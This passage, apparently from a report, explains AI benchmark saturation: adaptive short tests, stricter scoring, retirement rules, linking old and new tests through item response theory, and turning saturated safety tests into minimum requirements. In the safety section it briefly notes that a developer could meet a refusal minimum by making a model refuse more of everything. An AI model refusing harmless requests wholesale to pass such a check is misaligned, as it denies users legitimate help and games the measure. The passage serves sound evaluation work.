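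Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each of their three factors. Rank correlations with the full results were 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Randomly chosen items gave 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection helped mainly with truthfulness. For several single benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to predict the full score. With 50 items, random selection predicted it at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

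A short test can have a correlation of 0.90 and still fail to separate the best models. If it swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down a list of ten models, the correlation would still be 0.94. Short tests are good enough to check a model repeatedly during training, or to tell a careful model from a careless one.

Adaptive tests can't undo saturation either. They can find the hardest items in a benchmark, but if the best models pass those too, there are no harder items left to use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that their results don't show that the same items will stay informative for future models. Adaptive testing helps mainly indirectly, because the money saved on easy prompts can pay for new, harder ones.

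### Making the test harder

The simplest way to make a multiple-choice test harder is to add wrong answers. MMLU has four options per question and MMLU-Pro has ten, so pure guessing scores 10% on average instead of 25%. However, Hobbhahn and colleagues, who recommended MMLU-Pro in 2025, thought it might already be almost saturated, at least for models run with elaborate prompting.

Stricter scoring can have a larger effect without any new questions. GDP.pdf tests how well models read long professional documents. It has 100 documents and 1,275 grading criteria, about 13 per document, and a model gets credit for a document only if it meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra leads with 33.2%. If it were equally likely to meet each criterion, independently of the others, it would need to meet about 92% of them to get that score, so the same answers could look nearly saturated under partial credit.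 Real failures probably cluster in the hardest documents, in which case the share of criteria met would be lower. However, strict scoring also means that one faulty criterion can make a model fail a whole document.

An evaluator can also write harder tasks, but they are expensive and the new test is often small. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line, has 66 tasks. Artificial Analysis ran each one three times and reported 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 52.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. These scores are well below the ceiling, but with so few tasks, each has a standard error of about six points if we treat the tasks as a sample of all the work the test is meant to represent.

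Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests and regular changes to the questions, for example by rotating hidden subsets or collecting prompts that current models fail. Choosing prompts that current models fail puts those models at a disadvantage that a new model from another developer doesn't share, so the first scores after a change can overstate how well the new model does relative to them.

### When to retire a benchmark

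Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the EU treat a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its natural ceiling, which is 100% for most tests. The regulator would replace such a benchmark at the next six-monthly update.

The rule is easy to check, but it keeps benchmarks for too long. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025, yet the best score in their example, o3-mini's 97%, is two points below what the rule requires. They also suggest using only 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to save money. Each task is then worth two points, so only a perfect run is within one point of the ceiling. If the subset has the same share of flawed tasks as the whole benchmark, about eight of the 50 are flawed, and no model could honestly get a perfect score.

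Their proposal partly addresses this by letting the regulator lower the ceiling when items have wrong labels. For the full SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's audit would justify a ceiling of about 83.6%, and the three best models would then need to score 82.6%. But the regulator can't lower the ceiling until someone has done an audit. A rule could instead use the idea behind the saturation index and test whether the best models' scores differ by more than chance, which would not require knowing the ceiling.

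### Linking an old test to a new one

When a new test replaces an old one, models that took both can show how much harder the new one is. Under item response theory with a discrimination of 1, the logit of a model's score is its ability minus the test's difficulty. If both tests have this discrimination, subtracting the two logits removes the ability:

new difficulty − old difficulty = logit(old score) − logit(new score)

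Suppose a model scores 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. The logits are 1.992 and −0.995, so the new test is 2.987 logits harder. A later model takes only the new test and scores 60%, which has a logit of 0.405. Adding 2.987 gives 3.392, which converts to an expected score of 96.7% on the old test, so the later model can be added to the old series.

Errors in the scores carry over into the link. If each test has 100 independent items, the standard error of the difference is about 0.38 logits. This error alone means the implied score could be anywhere from 93% to 98%. Averaging over ten linking models would reduce the standard error to about 0.12 logits.

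The timing of the link matters even more. Going from 50% to 51% changes the logit by 0.04, but going from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70, so one lucky answer on a saturated 100-item test moves the link as much as 17 or 18 lucky answers in the middle of the scale. If the linking model had scored 98% on the old test instead of 88%, the standard error would be about 0.75, and the evaluator would need nearly four times as many linking models for the same precision. Evaluators should run both tests while the old one still separates models, so they need to have the replacement ready early.

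The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. If a regulator kept GPT-4o as its reference model while replacing the benchmarks, GPT-4o might eventually score 1% or 2% on tests written for much stronger models, and the difference between those two scores is again 0.70 logits. The regulator would have to switch to a newer reference model before GPT-4o's scores fell that low.

Equal discrimination is a strong assumption, and one linking model can't test it. With two or more, the evaluator can fit a line:

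logit(old score) = A × logit(new score) + B

where A is the old test's discrimination divided by the new test's. Add a second, weaker model that scores 70% on the old test. If it scores 10% on the new one, A is 0.95, and the assumption was reasonable. If it scores 15%, A is 1.55, and the later model's expected score on the old test rises from 96.7% to 98.5%. Five points in one weak model's result have halved the expected number of errors.

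Faulty items also distort the link. If errors in the answer key limit scores on the old test to 95%, the later model cannot reach the implied 96.7%. Dividing the 88% by 0.95 before taking the logit, then multiplying by 0.95 at the end, gives the later model an expected score of 93.2%. It is therefore better to repair the old test before linking it.

Linking two tests also assumes that they measure the same thing. If the new one measures agentic work and the old one measured factual knowledge, a model can improve on one without improving on the other, and no single difference in difficulty will fit every model. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits many links between tests jointly, which makes such disagreements easier to notice.

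### A series without links

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, so it changes when its tests change. The chart in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* shows GPT-5.2 leading version 4.0 in January 2026 with a score of 51. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led version 4.3 with 53. The tests had become harder in between, so a plot of the leading scores would wrongly suggest that AI had barely improved in eight months.

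Artificial Analysis (2026) says it had held back updates to keep the index stable while developers released major models. In version 4.2, it dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated and added GDP.pdf and AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office projects. It also corrected an answer key, reset the scale of two tests that rate models by comparing their answers, and made the grading of a coding test more reliable. Because of changes like these, a test can produce different scores under the same name. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder 4.0, and a banking test with one on business software.

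The models' relative positions also changed. On version 4.2, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra, and Astra was 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.3, Astra was level with Fable and 6 points ahead of Sol. Terminal-Bench 4.0 contributes 1.9 of those 6 points, because it has a weight of 10% and Astra leads Sol on it by 19.2 points.

An evaluator could try to link the two versions using models that appear in both, but the versions can disagree about the gap between those models. One version puts Astra's improvement over Sol at 4 points and the other at 6, and the index provides no basis for choosing which figure to carry forward. Both can be right, because the versions weight different skills. Publishing scores on the old and new versions side by side for a few months would at least show readers how much of a change in scores came from the tests.

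### Natural units run out too

METR's time horizons seem to avoid the need for linking because their unit, human working time, stays the same in every edition. A task that takes a skilled person 30 hours goes on the scale at 30 hours, so no model has to take both an old and a new test.

The time-horizon scale still needs tasks that models fail. METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, and a model's horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds more than half of the time even on the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond the data. In an invented example, the ten longest tasks take 16 hours each, and each doubling in length lowers the logit of success by 0.6. A model that completes six of the ten has a horizon of about 26 hours, and one that completes seven has a horizon of about 43 hours.

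METR's very uncertain estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of this effect. Longer tasks would narrow the range, but they take a long time to make. Measuring the human time on a 40-hour task with three experts would take 120 hours of paid work. The fit would also need many such tasks, since a few might be unusually easy or hard for reasons unrelated to their length.

### Saturated safety tests as minimum requirements

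A near-perfect score on a test of harmful requests is the goal. Retiring such a test could be dangerous, because a later model might fail it without anyone noticing.

An index can drop a saturated safety test from its average and use it as a minimum requirement instead. Suppose an index based on the HELM Safety results from November 2025 required at least 0.95 on SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam, where nearly all models do well, and averaged only the other three benchmarks. Grok 4 would fail the requirement with 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests. GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro would grow from 0.07 to 0.11, because the average would no longer include two tests on which these models differ little. An index that sets a minimum for refusing harmful requests also needs one for answering harmless requests. Otherwise, a developer can meet the refusal minimum by making the model refuse more of everything.

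Pass rates are a poor way to report results this close to the ceiling. A change from 99.0% to 99.9% looks small, but it removes nine out of ten failures. The failure rate makes that visible. It should come with an upper limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 prompts, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper limit is

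1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a model fails none of a benchmark's prompts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 prompts, so a model that passes all of them could still fail up to about 3% of similar requests. With 300 prompts, the limit is about 1.6% after one failure and 2.6% after three.

A saturated test also gives little evidence about which of two models is safer. Suppose one model fails none of 300 prompts and another fails three. If both were equally safe, all three failures would fall on the same model about a quarter of the time. A buyer shouldn't prefer the first model on that evidence alone, but can reasonably reject a third model that fails 30 of the prompts.

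Prompts written to resemble each other are not independent, so the real limits are wider than these. Plain prompts reveal little about jailbreaks, so an evaluator can keep them as a requirement and put harder attacks in the index. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis announced a Safety Index that combines four public tests with one of its own, which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index also counts whether models answer harmless requests. Attackers will find new techniques, so evaluators will have to update the adversarial part and link its scores more often than they do for the plain prompts.
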